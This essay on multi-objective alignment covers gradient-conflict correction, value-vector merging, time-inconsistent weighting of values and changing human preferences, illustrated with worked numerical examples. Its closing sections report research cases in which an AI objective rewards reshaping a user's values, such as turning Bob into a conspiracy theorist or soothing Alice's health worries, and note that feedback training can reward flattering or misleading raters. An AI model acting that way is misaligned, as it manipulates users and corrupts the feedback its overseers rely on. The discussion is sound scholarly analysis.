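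We can see what clipping does in a made-up model with two parameters. Let *g₁* = (1, 0) and *g₂* = (−1, 1), which conflict. The user gives the first objective a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.2, and *c* is 0.8. In step 3 the best shares are about 0.22 and 0.78. Clipping keeps the first share the same and cuts the second to 0.2. The last two columns of the table below show how fast each loss falls at the start of the step.

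| Method | Direction used | Fall in loss 1 | Fall in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum only | (0.60, 0.20) | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Correction without clipping | (0.31, 0.61) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Correction with clipping | (0.66, 0.70) | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The weighted sum makes the second objective worse. Without clipping, the correction helps both objectives equally, although the user cares four times as much about the first. With clipping, both improve, and most of the improvement goes to the first. But if *c* were 0.4, the setting Chen and colleagues chose for several of their models, the second loss in this example would still rise slightly.

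Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, training settles only at points where no small step would reduce both losses at once. They also prove that the gradient of the weighted sum of the losses is zero at these points. Their method therefore finds a better route to a trade-off that the user's weights still describe. However, a large model has many points where this gradient is zero, and the route affects which one it reaches.

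In the summary experiments, two rival methods generally improved the objective with the larger weight while worsening the other, whereas the new method improved both. Chen and colleagues also tested helpfulness against harmlessness, using GPT-5.1 to compare the answers with priority given to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the new method won between 53% and 77% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%, so in some pairings it won fewer than half. The models tested were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), and the win rates rely on a language model's judgment.

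Another approach is to train one model for each objective and combine them afterwards. In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a copy of a base model on each objective, then subtract the base model's parameters from each copy's to get a *value vector*. Adding a weighted combination of these vectors to the base model should give a model with some of each quality, but in practice the vectors interfere with each other. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that makes each new vector as statistically independent as possible of the earlier ones. They also let the weights add up to more than 1, try many combinations, and keep the Pareto-optimal ones.

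They tested each part separately on about 160,000 dialogues that Anthropic had collected. Other models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores have no natural unit, but higher is better.

| Version | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Vectors combined, neither addition | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Larger weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Independent vectors only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
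| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement comes from making the vectors independent, which improves both scores. At least some of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was therefore a side effect of how the models were combined. Similarly, a father may think he has to choose between Italian and football when the problem is that both are booked for Tuesday.

*VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent the interference by filtering the training data. For each pair of answers, it calculates how much better the preferred answer is on each value, then measures how closely these gaps agree. If the preferred answer is 2 points more helpful but 1 point less harmless, the agreement is about 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. A strict filter keeps only pairs above about 0.71. With two values, this means the preferred answer must be better on both. The method then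 trains a model for each value on the remaining pairs and combines the models.

This may well produce models that combine smoothly, but it discards the examples in which somebody had to choose between two values. If Chen and colleagues had applied the strict filter to their summaries, they would have lost at least 60% of the data. Bao and colleagues similarly object to filtering out examples on which people disagree, because those examples reveal a conflict. An assistant trained only on evenings when the tennis player could both practise and see her friends would learn little about which she prefers when she can't do both.

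Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) leave more of the choice to the user in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*. Their model has one shared body and a separate output layer, or *head*, for each objective. Each head scores the possible next words, and the user can pick one head or set weights for combining them, without retraining the model. They tested this on mathematics, human values and tutoring, and report that changing these weights moved the model smoothly towards the chosen objective with limited interference between objectives.

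Adding the heads' scores is closer to the product rule than to a weighted average, because the scores are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a constant, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one head gives three possible words probabilities of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30, and the other gives them 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30. Averaging the probabilities would favour the first two words, at 0.35 each. Adding the scores with equal weights favours the third word, which is the compromise, like plan C, and gives it a probability of about 0.45.

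### Do weights hide an ethical choice?

A developer who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 is deciding how much harm to risk for more helpful answers, and users may never learn that anyone made this decision. Bao and colleagues add that a single score can't show whether a system stayed safe by being useless or became useful by breaking a firm rule. The same objection applies when the assistant weighs one person's values. If it sets *w* to 0.6 and gives the tennis player a plan for a full-time tour, it has settled a very personal question without asking her. Equal weights wouldn't be neutral, since they also imply a judgment about how much calm is worth.

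The usual reply is that people still make trade-offs when they refuse to use numbers. Suppose the tennis player won't discuss weights and simply picks C. By choosing C over A, she gives up five points of achievement for four points of calm, so those four points of calm must be worth at least as much to her. By choosing C over B, she gives up five points of calm for four points of achievement. Anyone who chooses consistently reveals trade-offs like these, and if an assistant states them openly, the player can at least dispute them.

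This reply is right about trade-offs but doesn't justify fixed weights. At a fixed exchange rate, four points of calm can't be worth five of achievement while four points of achievement are worth five of calm. Her choices do make sense if an extra point of each value matters more to her when she has little of that value. If the assistant adds up the square roots of her scores, C beats A by 4.47 to 4.16. If it adds up their logarithms, it gets the same ranking as the product rule. So her choice of C implies a trade-off whose rate changes with how much of each value she already has.

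It also matters whether the assistant sets the weights before she has seen the options or learns them from her choices. If it asks her for weights in January and follows them all year, it may commit her to exchanges she would have refused had she seen them. She may not know how much calm matters to her until she reads what a year on tour would be like. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a chat interface for problems with several objectives, assumes that people usually explore a wide range of solutions to learn what they like, then concentrate on the most promising ones. An assistant could help her do this by describing A, B and C in detail and asking what she dislikes about each before it calculates anything.

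One of the simulated users in *ParetoChat* is a language model that can look up a score for how much it prefers each solution. A real person has no such score, and if two plans are on a par for her, no score could represent her preferences correctly. The assistant can still show her what she would gain and lose from each plan, and leave the choice to her.

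## Can values that exclude each other be satisfied in turn?

The tennis player can't tour full time and spend a quiet year at her club in the same year, but she could do one this year and the other next year. Plan A, the tour, scores 10 for achievement and 1 for calm, and plan B, the club, scores 1 and 10. If she alternates between them, she averages 5.5 on each value, which is better than plan C, the half-year of regional tournaments, which scores 5 on each. Unlike a coin toss between A and B, alternating gives her both the year on tour and the year at her club.

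Whether this is better than C depends on the period over which the assistant judges her life. It can score each year separately and average the scores, or it can average her achievement and calm over many years and score those averages.

| Rule | Alternating, each year scored separately | Alternating, averages scored | Plan C, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 10 | 30.25 | 25 |
| Worst score | 1 | 5.5 | 5 |
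| Sum with equal weights of ½ | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

Designers face the same choice in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a *return* is the total reward that a system collects for one objective over a run of its task. Returns vary from run to run. A designer can apply a rule to the average returns, or apply it to each run's returns and then average the scores. If each year counts as a run, the product rule gives alternation a score of 30.25 by the first method and 10 by the second. A weighted sum gives the same score by both methods, so an assistant that uses a weighted sum never has to choose between them.

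### How long should the period be?

A year is an arbitrary period for judging her plans. Under Plan C she already takes turns, competing for half the year and resting for the other half, but an assistant that judged every month separately might rate the plan badly. The period should depend on how long she can go without something before she minds, which differs between values. Nobody can get by on sixteen hours of sleep one night and none the next, although that averages eight, but one good holiday a year may be enough.

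The assistant could therefore average each value over a different period, perhaps a day for sleep, a month for calm and five years for achievement, and then combine the averages. With those periods, alternating years looks poor because she would go twelve months at a time with almost no calm. Shorter turns would be better for her calm, but she needs time to regain her form and to wind down when she switches. Suppose each switch therefore takes one point off both values that year. If she switches every year, she averages 4.5 on each value, which is worse than plan C. If she switches every three years, she averages about 5.2, but she has to wait three years for a quiet year.

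People also get used to things, so an assistant making a forty-year plan can't assume that one year's scores will hold for the rest. Her third straight year on tour might be dull, and then a break would do her good. Or she might come home too restless to enjoy the club until the year is nearly over.

Some values can't be satisfied in turn. A husband who is faithful every other year hasn't half satisfied his wish to be a faithful husband. Lifelong fidelity is a whole-life value, and its score is more like the lowest yearly score than the average. Commitments to other people can be like this too, depending on what someone has promised. A sailor can be away for six months of every year if his family agreed to that, but nobody can raise a child in alternate years. And a woman who alternates yearly between law and philosophy may never become good at either, because both take years of unbroken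 work.

### Does the order matter?

Averages don't depend on order, so ten years on tour followed by ten at the club have the same averages as the reverse. The philosopher David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that a life's value is not in general the sum of how well each moment goes. He compares someone who has a deprived childhood, early setbacks, success in middle age and a peaceful retirement with someone who has a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then disasters and a miserable old age. Even if the good and bad moments match exactly, Velleman thinks most people would call the improving life better. For his argument to work, that opinion only has to be reasonable, since treating a life's value as a simple sum would rule it out in advance.

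He adds that if a life's value were the sum of the value of its moments, every good year would permanently raise the lowest value that life could end with. But nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography and concludes that its subject has already secured fifteen years' worth of value.

People who think a life's value is the sum of its moments' value can reply that we imagine the joys and miseries of later life as more intense without noticing it. Velleman doubts this, and he also doubts that success counts for more just because it comes late. A politician who could have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else about them, would probably have no strong preference. He would care if he learned that the late success would end a long climb, or that the early success would come before a sudden fall.

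Velleman argues that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. Suppose a politician struggles for years and then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires. He might be equally well off from day to day afterwards, but only the election makes his struggles worthwhile. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage may lead to happiness with the same person or to divorce and a happy second marriage. Velleman prefers the life in which the first marriage becomes happy, because the bad years then contribute to the later happiness.

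If the tennis player agrees with him, her assistant has to be careful about how it helps her succeed. After ten years of trying to win a title, she may want the eleventh year to build on the other ten. If the assistant helps her succeed in a way that makes all that work irrelevant, the yearly scores will be good, but she may feel that she wasted a decade.

Another text, also titled *Well-Being and Time*, takes the opposing view. It holds that we should judge a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad, that all periods count equally, and that the story of a life matters only when it affects someone's experience. On this view, regret over a failed marriage makes a person's life worse, but the order of events does her no harm if she never looks back.

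Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, agrees with Velleman that a life's value is more than the sum of the value of its moments, but doubts that the life's story explains why. He imagines two people who die by sheer bad luck in early adulthood. One went from deprivation to precocious triumphs, and the other from a blissful childhood to struggle and deprivation. Fletcher thinks the first life is better, and that its narrative can't explain why. He proposes instead that how well someone is doing at the end of life counts for more than at any other point. Velleman could answer that anyone who hears of a deprived child who later triumphs will imagine a story of how she did it.

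Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, asks why a life that improves over time is appealing. According to Fletcher, Dorsey holds that later events can change how good an earlier moment was for someone at the time. His example is O. J. Simpson, whose later downfall made his Heisman Trophy, an award for college American football, worth less to him. If Dorsey is right, the assistant can't give this year a final score, because later events could still change how good it was.

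If the tennis player herself cares about the order of the years, the assistant should compare whole sequences of years with her, not just their averages.

### Values with different degrees of patience

Taking turns also depends on keeping to the schedule. This is harder when delay matters more for some of a person's values than for others.

A *discount factor* is the fraction of its importance that a benefit keeps for each period of delay. With a factor of 1, delay makes no difference. With a factor of 0.5 per month, a benefit counts half as much if it is one month away and a quarter as much if it is two months away.

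Suppose the tennis player is planning a trip with her old doubles partner. It would serve friendship, with a discount factor of 1, and adventure, with a factor of 0.5, and she gives the two values equal weight. A short trip in two months would provide 10 units of each. A longer trip in three months would provide 12 units of each. Seen from today, the totals are

Short trip: ½ × 10 × (1 + 0.25) = 6.25
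Long trip: ½ × 12 × (1 + 0.125) = 6.75

So the assistant plans the long trip. Two months later it resets the weights to one half each and does the sum again:

Short trip, now: ½ × 10 × (1 + 1) = 10
Long trip, in a month: ½ × 12 × (1 + 0.5) = 9

Now it recommends the short trip, although she has learned nothing new and cares about friendship and adventure exactly as she did before. Preferences that reverse a plan merely because time has passed are *time-inconsistent*. The long trip is 20% better than the short one. Seen from today, waiting from the second month to the third lowers a trip's value by only 10%, so the long trip is still worth more. Once the second month arrives, the same wait lowers the value by 25%, which is enough to make the short trip worth more.

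In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) study agents who choose a plan together, and who may be several motives within one person. They prove that a weighted sum of the agents' utilities always has a *present bias*, meaning more impatience about near choices than distant ones, if it gives weight to agents who differ only in their discount factors. If the discount factors *δ* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the combined weight on a benefit *t* periods away is the average of *δᵗ*, which is 1/(1 + *t*).

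Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example. On Monday, $16 on Tuesday is worth 16/2 = 8 and $30 on Wednesday is worth 30/3 = 10, so waiting for the $30 seems better. On Tuesday, the $16 is worth 16 and the $30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so taking the $16 seems better.

Repeated reversals can be worse than one. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Adding up the two values gives these totals:

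| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the same calculation gives the same answer tomorrow and every day after, so the person never starts work and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

### Why fixed weights can't solve the problem

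Pitis proves that no way of combining values can meet all of these conditions when their discount factors may differ:

1. The preferences that go with each value, and the combined preferences, obey the standard rules for choice under uncertainty. Among other things, these require a complete ranking without cycles.
2. They are also *dynamically consistent*. What someone prefers today for tomorrow is what she will prefer when tomorrow comes.
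3. If two plans are equally good on every value taken separately, they are equally good overall.
4. The method works for any set of values that meets the first two conditions, and every value can affect the result.

The theorem also assumes that preferences are *Markovian*, meaning they depend on the present situation and the choices ahead, not on how the person got there.

The main step of the proof needs little mathematics. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, conditions 1 and 3 force the combined score to be a weighted sum with fixed weights *w₁* and *w₂*. Take two plans that differ only from next month onwards. Let *D₁* and *D₂* be the advantage of one plan over the other on each value, as judged next month. Judged today, each advantage shrinks by its own discount factor, *γ₁* or *γ₂*, so the total advantage is

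*w₁γ₁D₁* + *w₂γ₂D₂*

Dynamic consistency requires today's total to be next month's total multiplied by a single combined factor *γ*:

*γ*(*w₁D₁* + *w₂D₂*)

These two expressions are equal for all values of *D₁* and *D₂* only if *γ₁* = *γ₂* = *γ*. In the trip example, the factors are 1 and 0.5, so no combined factor works.

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. After each period, the assistant multiplies the weight on each value by that value's discount factor. It can then divide all the weights by a common number, which doesn't affect the choice between trips. It has to carry forward only one extra quantity per value, not a full record of her life. By the second month, the weight on friendship is still 0.5, and the weight on adventure has fallen to 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125. The totals are now

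Short trip, now: 10 × (0.5 + 0.125) = 6.25
Long trip, in a month: 12 × (0.5 + 0.125 × 0.5) = 6.75

These are the original figures, so the assistant keeps to the long trip. The remedy also gets the procrastinator to start working. On the second day, the weights are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play, and starting work at once scores 2.70, slightly more than the 2.68 for playing one more day.

A serious drawback is that after a year, the weight on adventure would be 1/4,096 of the weight on friendship, although she might love adventure as much as ever. To follow her original plan, the assistant would almost entirely neglect adventure instead of satisfying the two values in turn. Pitis accepts that nobody should have to follow their earliest preferences forever, and suggests two compromises.

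One option is to reset the weights every *N* periods. The procrastinator would then play one day in every *N* and work on the others, which is a reasonable schedule. The other option, *historical discounting*, mixes some of the original weight back in after each period. If the mixture is 90% carried weight and 10% original weight, and the combined factor is 1, adventure's share in the trip example settles at about 15% instead of shrinking to nothing. The tennis player would still take the long trip.

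### Would one discount factor for everything help?

Using the same intermediate discount factor for all her values to avoid the problem can go wrong, as an example adapted from Jackson and Yariv shows. Each plan provides some number of units in each of three months, starting now. The other columns give the plan's total at three discount factors.

| Plan | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
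| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose a person has two values, with discount factors of 0 and 1. The plan 11, 4, 16 beats 10, 10, 10 on both values. But an assistant that uses the average discount factor, 0.5, will choose 10, 10, 10.

Choosing by a majority of her values doesn't work either. If she has three values, one for each factor, then (11, 4, 16) beats (10, 10, 10) on two of them, (12, 4, 13) beats (11, 4, 16) on two, and (10, 10, 10) beats (12, 4, 13) on two, so the assistant could keep switching among the three without ever settling on one.

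Jackson and Yariv's main theorem covers every smooth way of combining the agents' discounted sums into one score, including many that aren't weighted sums. If the score is time-consistent and never ranks a plan above one that is better for every agent, it must use one agent's discount factor and can't depend on the sums of agents whose factor is different.

Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that this definition of time consistency is too strict. It requires both that later choices follow earlier plans and that the same ranking of future plans apply at every date. Without the second requirement, a weighted sum can stay consistent while still counting everyone. They prove that each person's weight must then shrink in proportion to that person's discount factor, which is Pitis's rule. They also show that this is equivalent to judging everything from a fixed starting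 date with constant weights. Choosing whether to reset the weights or carry them forward is therefore another choice about the period over which to judge a life.

Their case for a fixed starting date is about two people, the twins Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of money at 60. Ada spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves hers. Ten years later, a planner who started afresh would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which most people would find unfair.

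Fairness is less relevant within one person, because the woman who spent her thirties on adventures and neglected her friends had those adventures herself. If she says at 40 that she has had enough adventure, it makes sense to count the past decade's adventures. If she misses adventure as much as ever, the assistant has a reason not to count them.

### Do the theorems apply to one person's values?

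Pitis says the objectives may be one individual's competing interests. Jackson and Yariv conclude in *Collective Time Preferences*, an abstract of their work, that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent, and they suggest that this could explain why individuals behave inconsistently. It could, but showing that different degrees of patience produce reversals doesn't show that they cause the reversals we see in people.

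Jackson and Yariv's experiments don't settle this either. They asked people to choose for others with assigned discount factors, and three quarters of the choosers showed present bias. But Millner and Heal object that everyone made one-off choices, so the experimenters never saw whether anyone would abandon a plan once it was under way.

Both theorems also assume that each value comes with its own complete ranking of plans and its own attitude to delay. That is natural for Ada and Bertha but less so for friendship and adventure. The tennis player may want adventure soon because her knees are getting worse, not because she is impatient, and she may be happy to wait if the assistant can cure them. Pitis leaves open whether there is a right degree of patience that all objectives should share. If the tennis player decided on reflection that delay should count equally for all her values, the impossibility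 would disappear.

Her rankings may also have gaps. If two options are on a par for her, so that a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other, her preferences break Pitis's first condition. Whole-life values fall outside both theorems because Pitis, like Jackson and Yariv, calculates a plan's worth from what happens at separate moments. Someone who cares about the order of events in her life needs an assistant that remembers the past, even if all her values are equally patient.

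The results do apply to someone whose values really differ in patience and otherwise add up over time. Her assistant should keep a record of what she planned and when, because it can't detect a reversal from her current preferences alone. If the tennis player asks for the short trip when the second month arrives, the assistant can remind her why she chose the long one and ask whether she has changed her mind or is just tired of waiting.

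## When a person's values change, which version of the person should the assistant serve?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order her fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which of her preferences the assistant should act on. Refusing would overrule an adult about her own dinner, but ordering the food would break a rule she made because she expected to want unhealthy food.

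The case is fairly easy if Alice's values haven't changed. She may be hungry but care about her health as much as ever. Her preference has reversed, but the assistant can remind her of a plan she still believes in. The case is much harder if she has come to care about different things. Perhaps after a year of steamed vegetables she has decided that long dinners with her friends matter more to her than a few extra years of life. Bricker, in *Prudence*, points out that a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with her concept of it at another. If that has happened to Alice, the assistant can't resolve the conflict by asking what she really cares about, because her answer depends on when it asks.

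### Present desires or a lifetime of them

One policy is to serve whatever the person wants now. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* discusses a version of this, the present-aim theory. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a person should act on her present aims and give no special weight to future ones. An assistant that applied this to Alice's momentary wants would order the fast food. Alice would stay in charge, and she could reinstate the rule tomorrow if she regretted the meal.

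An assistant that always obeyed the latest request couldn't hold people to plans they had made earlier, even if they had asked it to. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who want this kind of help, such as smokers who can't keep to plans they agree are good for them and so ask someone else to enforce the rules.

Parfit describes a case with higher stakes. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. If he asks at fifty, a wife who served his present desires would consent. She might be right to, since he may have had good reasons for changing his mind, and his twenty-five-year-old self has no obvious right to command him. But she would be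 wrong to act as if he had never asked her to refuse.

We could instead count every desire a person has during her life, including those of both the earlier and the later Alice. Parfit objects to this with the example of an addictive drug. Suppose someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which is always available. You will satisfy thousands of strong desires that you wouldn't otherwise have had. If we judge your life by adding up its satisfied desires, the injection has improved it, yet hardly anyone would accept the injection.

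Parfit's remedy is to count only desires about one's life as a whole, or about large parts of it. For example, you would rather not be addicted to a drug, however many doses you would get. This helps with addiction and passing cravings, but not with Alice if her values have really changed, because each version of her has a view about her whole life.

### Giving each version a weight

According to Carroll and colleagues, Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that a person facing a choice should take a weighted average of how her different selves would value the options. The proposal covers choices that change what someone values. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) gives becoming a parent as an example.

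Suppose the earlier Alice scores a healthy dinner at 8 and fast food at 2, and the later Alice scores them at 3 and 10. If the earlier Alice gets weight *w* and the later one gets 1 − *w*, the totals are

Healthy dinner: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*
Fast food: 2*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 8*w*

The healthy dinner wins if *w* is above 7/13, or about 0.54.

If the assistant gives the present self a little more weight than the others, say 0.6, its choice can change as the present self changes. When Alice makes her rule, the earlier version is the present one, and the healthy dinner scores 6.0 to fast food's 5.2. When she asks for fast food, the later version is the present one, so *w* drops to 0.4 and fast food scores 6.8 to the healthy dinner's 5.0. Carroll and colleagues make the general objection that even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans if a person reassesses them at every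 decision. The tennis player's assistant had the same problem when it kept resetting its weights on friendship and adventure.

A defender of the proposal could reply that inconsistency isn't always a fault. If Alice has really changed, dropping the old plan may be sensible. That seems right, but then the assistant can't use the weights to decide whether to keep its promise to her.

Carroll and colleagues also doubt that we can separate a person's present values from the weights she gives her other selves. Someone who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist has presumably considered that she might enjoy it. If an assistant gives her future enjoyment its own weight, it counts something she has already rejected.

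### When the choice decides who will judge it

Alice's values changed before she asked for the food, but in other cases a person's choice determines which values she will have afterwards. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) imagines that you are deciding whether to marry and know that, whether you marry or stay single, you will then prefer the other.

Bykvist answers that a life should be judged only by how you would feel about it while living it. Suppose the married you would score marriage at 4 and single life at 9, and the single you would score single life at 3 and marriage at 5. If we added up all four scores, single life would win by 12 to 9. Bykvist excludes the 9 and the 5, because each is for a life you wouldn't be living when you gave the score. That leaves 4 for marriage and 3 for single life, so you should marry, even though you would then prefer to be single. McKerlie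 (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, agrees with this solution in its broadest form.

This is attractive because the opinion of the person who lives the life seems to matter more than the opinion of someone who doesn't exist. Carroll and colleagues object that it trusts the future self's judgement. If an assistant could turn a user into someone who loved whatever was easiest to provide, that user would rate his life very highly. Bykvist was writing about a person's own choices, where this is less of a danger because most people can't remake themselves at will.

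The marriage case also causes trouble for the desire theory of wellbeing. Whether you marry or stay single, your preferences will then imply that the other life would have been better for you. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that the problem is worse than an unstable standard, because the theory risks incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us.

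In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul adds another difficulty by discussing experiences that change what you care about and that you can't fully imagine beforehand. A woman deciding whether to have a child doesn't know what being a parent will be like for her, and she may care about different things once she is one. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul argues that there is no rational basis for a decision that changes the self. Pettigrew's weighted average is partly a reply to this, since a person can average over her possible future selves even when she doesn't know which one she will become, but Paul wasn't convinced by it.

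A superintelligent assistant could remove some of the ignorance. It might predict quite accurately that the woman would be glad to be a mother, and even describe an ordinary day in that life. But she could reasonably reply that of course a mother would approve of motherhood, and ask why that should persuade her now. She can't settle that with better predictions, because she is asking whether the approval that counts is her own now or that of the mother she would become.

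### A model in which the reward function changes

Carroll and colleagues turn these questions into mathematics so that they can compare possible rules for an AI system. The standard model of a system that learns from rewards, a Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Theirs, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, lets the reward function change. It has five parts:

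- a set of states *s* of the outside world
- a set of *cognitive states* *θ* that the person could be in, each of which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions *a* for the AI
- the probability that action *a*, taken in states *s* and *θ*, leads to new states *s′* and *θ′*
- a reward function *R_θ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for each cognitive state

A person in one cognitive state can therefore judge what happens while she is in another. In January, Alice had a view about what the assistant should do when she was hungry in June. The model doesn't distinguish hunger from a change of values, since either can change *θ*. Carroll and colleagues accept this because current methods of learning rewards from people don't reliably separate the two either.

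A *policy* *π* is a rule that tells the AI what to do in every situation. Over *H* steps, the version of the person in cognitive state *θ* gives the policy an expected total of

*U_θ*(*π*) = the expected sum of *R_θ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) over all *H* steps

A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy maximizes *U_θ* for every version of the person that some policy could bring about. If all of Alice's possible versions agree on the best policy, it doesn't matter which one the assistant serves. If they don't, the designers have to choose an objective, which determines whose scores count at each step. They can't derive this choice from the mathematics, but once they have made it, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single reward function.

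### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the simplest example, an AI system can either show a man named Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. Showing him one makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to normal. Bob has firm opinions in both states.

| Action | Score from the original Bob | Score from the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show a conspiracy theory | −100 | +100 |
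| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Over three steps, the original Bob scores constant exposure at −300 and constant inaction at +30. The conspiracy theorist scores constant exposure at +300 and constant inaction at −300. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system adds up each step's score from whichever Bob is present when it acts. The original Bob judges the first exposure, and the conspiracy theorist judges all the later ones. Over *H* steps the totals are

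Always expose: −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2)
Always do nothing: 10*H*

With two steps, inaction scores 20 and exposure scores 0. With three, exposure scores 100 and inaction scores 30, and the gap grows with every further step. The system therefore turns Bob into someone he didn't want to become, because the new Bob is highly satisfied with what it does for him.

Adding up the scores this way is meaningful only if the two Bobs use a common scale, and nobody has a good way to check that they do. Someone could defend the method by saying that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first exposure at −10,000. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

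The same incentive exists in cases other than Bob's. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible reward functions and can't change back once she has changed, in a setting where the outcome of every action is certain. They prove that if the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run, any policy that maximises the total score over a long enough period will change her.

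### Derek the reluctant poet

Another example, based on one of Parfit's, has the opposite problem. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing to become one. His assistant could motivate him, but once he was living as a poet, he would be averse to it and would score each further step at −10.

Suppose the ambitious Derek scores each step of the poet's life at +10, and doing nothing scores zero. If he judges all of the next ten steps, the total is +100. If each step is instead scored by Derek as he is when he lives through it, the first step scores +10 and the other nine total −90, which adds up to −80. An assistant that serves the ambitious Derek, who gave the instructions, will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he wants to stop by the second step.

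Carroll and colleagues label inaction the desirable result here, but admit that readers may disagree with such labels. I am not sure about this one. Derek said that happiness wasn't the point, so an assistant that left him alone because he would be unhappy would be ignoring what he told it. The better reason to let him stop is that the poet no longer wants the life. An assistant could respect both versions of Derek by helping him spend one summer writing poems, which would test his ambition without committing him to it.

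### Eight objectives and how each fails

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, Bob starts out as his original self.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Left alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Pushed to write until the last step |
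| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Pushed to write |
| Natural shifts reward | Whoever he would have been without the AI | Left alone | Pushed to write |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the AI doesn't affect how he changes | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The present person, one step ahead | Left alone | Pushed to write |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
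| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Left alone | Left alone |

*Real-time reward*, the sum that ruined Bob, can even favour something that every version of a person rejects. Suppose an assistant can put its user in an elated mood in which she scores everything 20 points higher. In her ordinary mood she gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being put in that mood. When elated she gives them 25 and 20, so both versions of her prefer being left alone. Over three steps, with each step scored in her mood at the time, leaving her alone scores 15, but elating her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this objective, since they count a user's clicks as she makes them.

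*Final reward* appeals to the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but the assistant can influence the values they judge by. If Alice's assistant aims at her eventual satisfaction, it may find that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat well, leaving her truly satisfied with a diet that would once have horrified her. In Derek's case, the best plan under this objective is for the assistant to make him write until the final step and then stop pushing, presumably so that he goes back to admiring poets and approves of everything that happened. Under some simplifying assumptions, the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after it may have flattered or misled them.

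*Initial reward* removes the incentive to make a person easier to please, but it can keep her as she is. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers anyway, it will draw him back in. Asking him again every year may not help, since by then he may make the same request. A therapy chatbot could go on encouraging a client's unhealthy habits of thought because he endorsed them at the first session. Serving the initial person can also turn him into somebody else, as in Derek's case.

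*Natural shifts reward* is meant to avoid this by using the values the person would have developed if the AI had never acted. It allows for growing up, but not for growth that depends on the AI's help, and a person's natural development may not be for the better. Derek would naturally have kept dreaming about poetry, so the assistant still pushes him into it.

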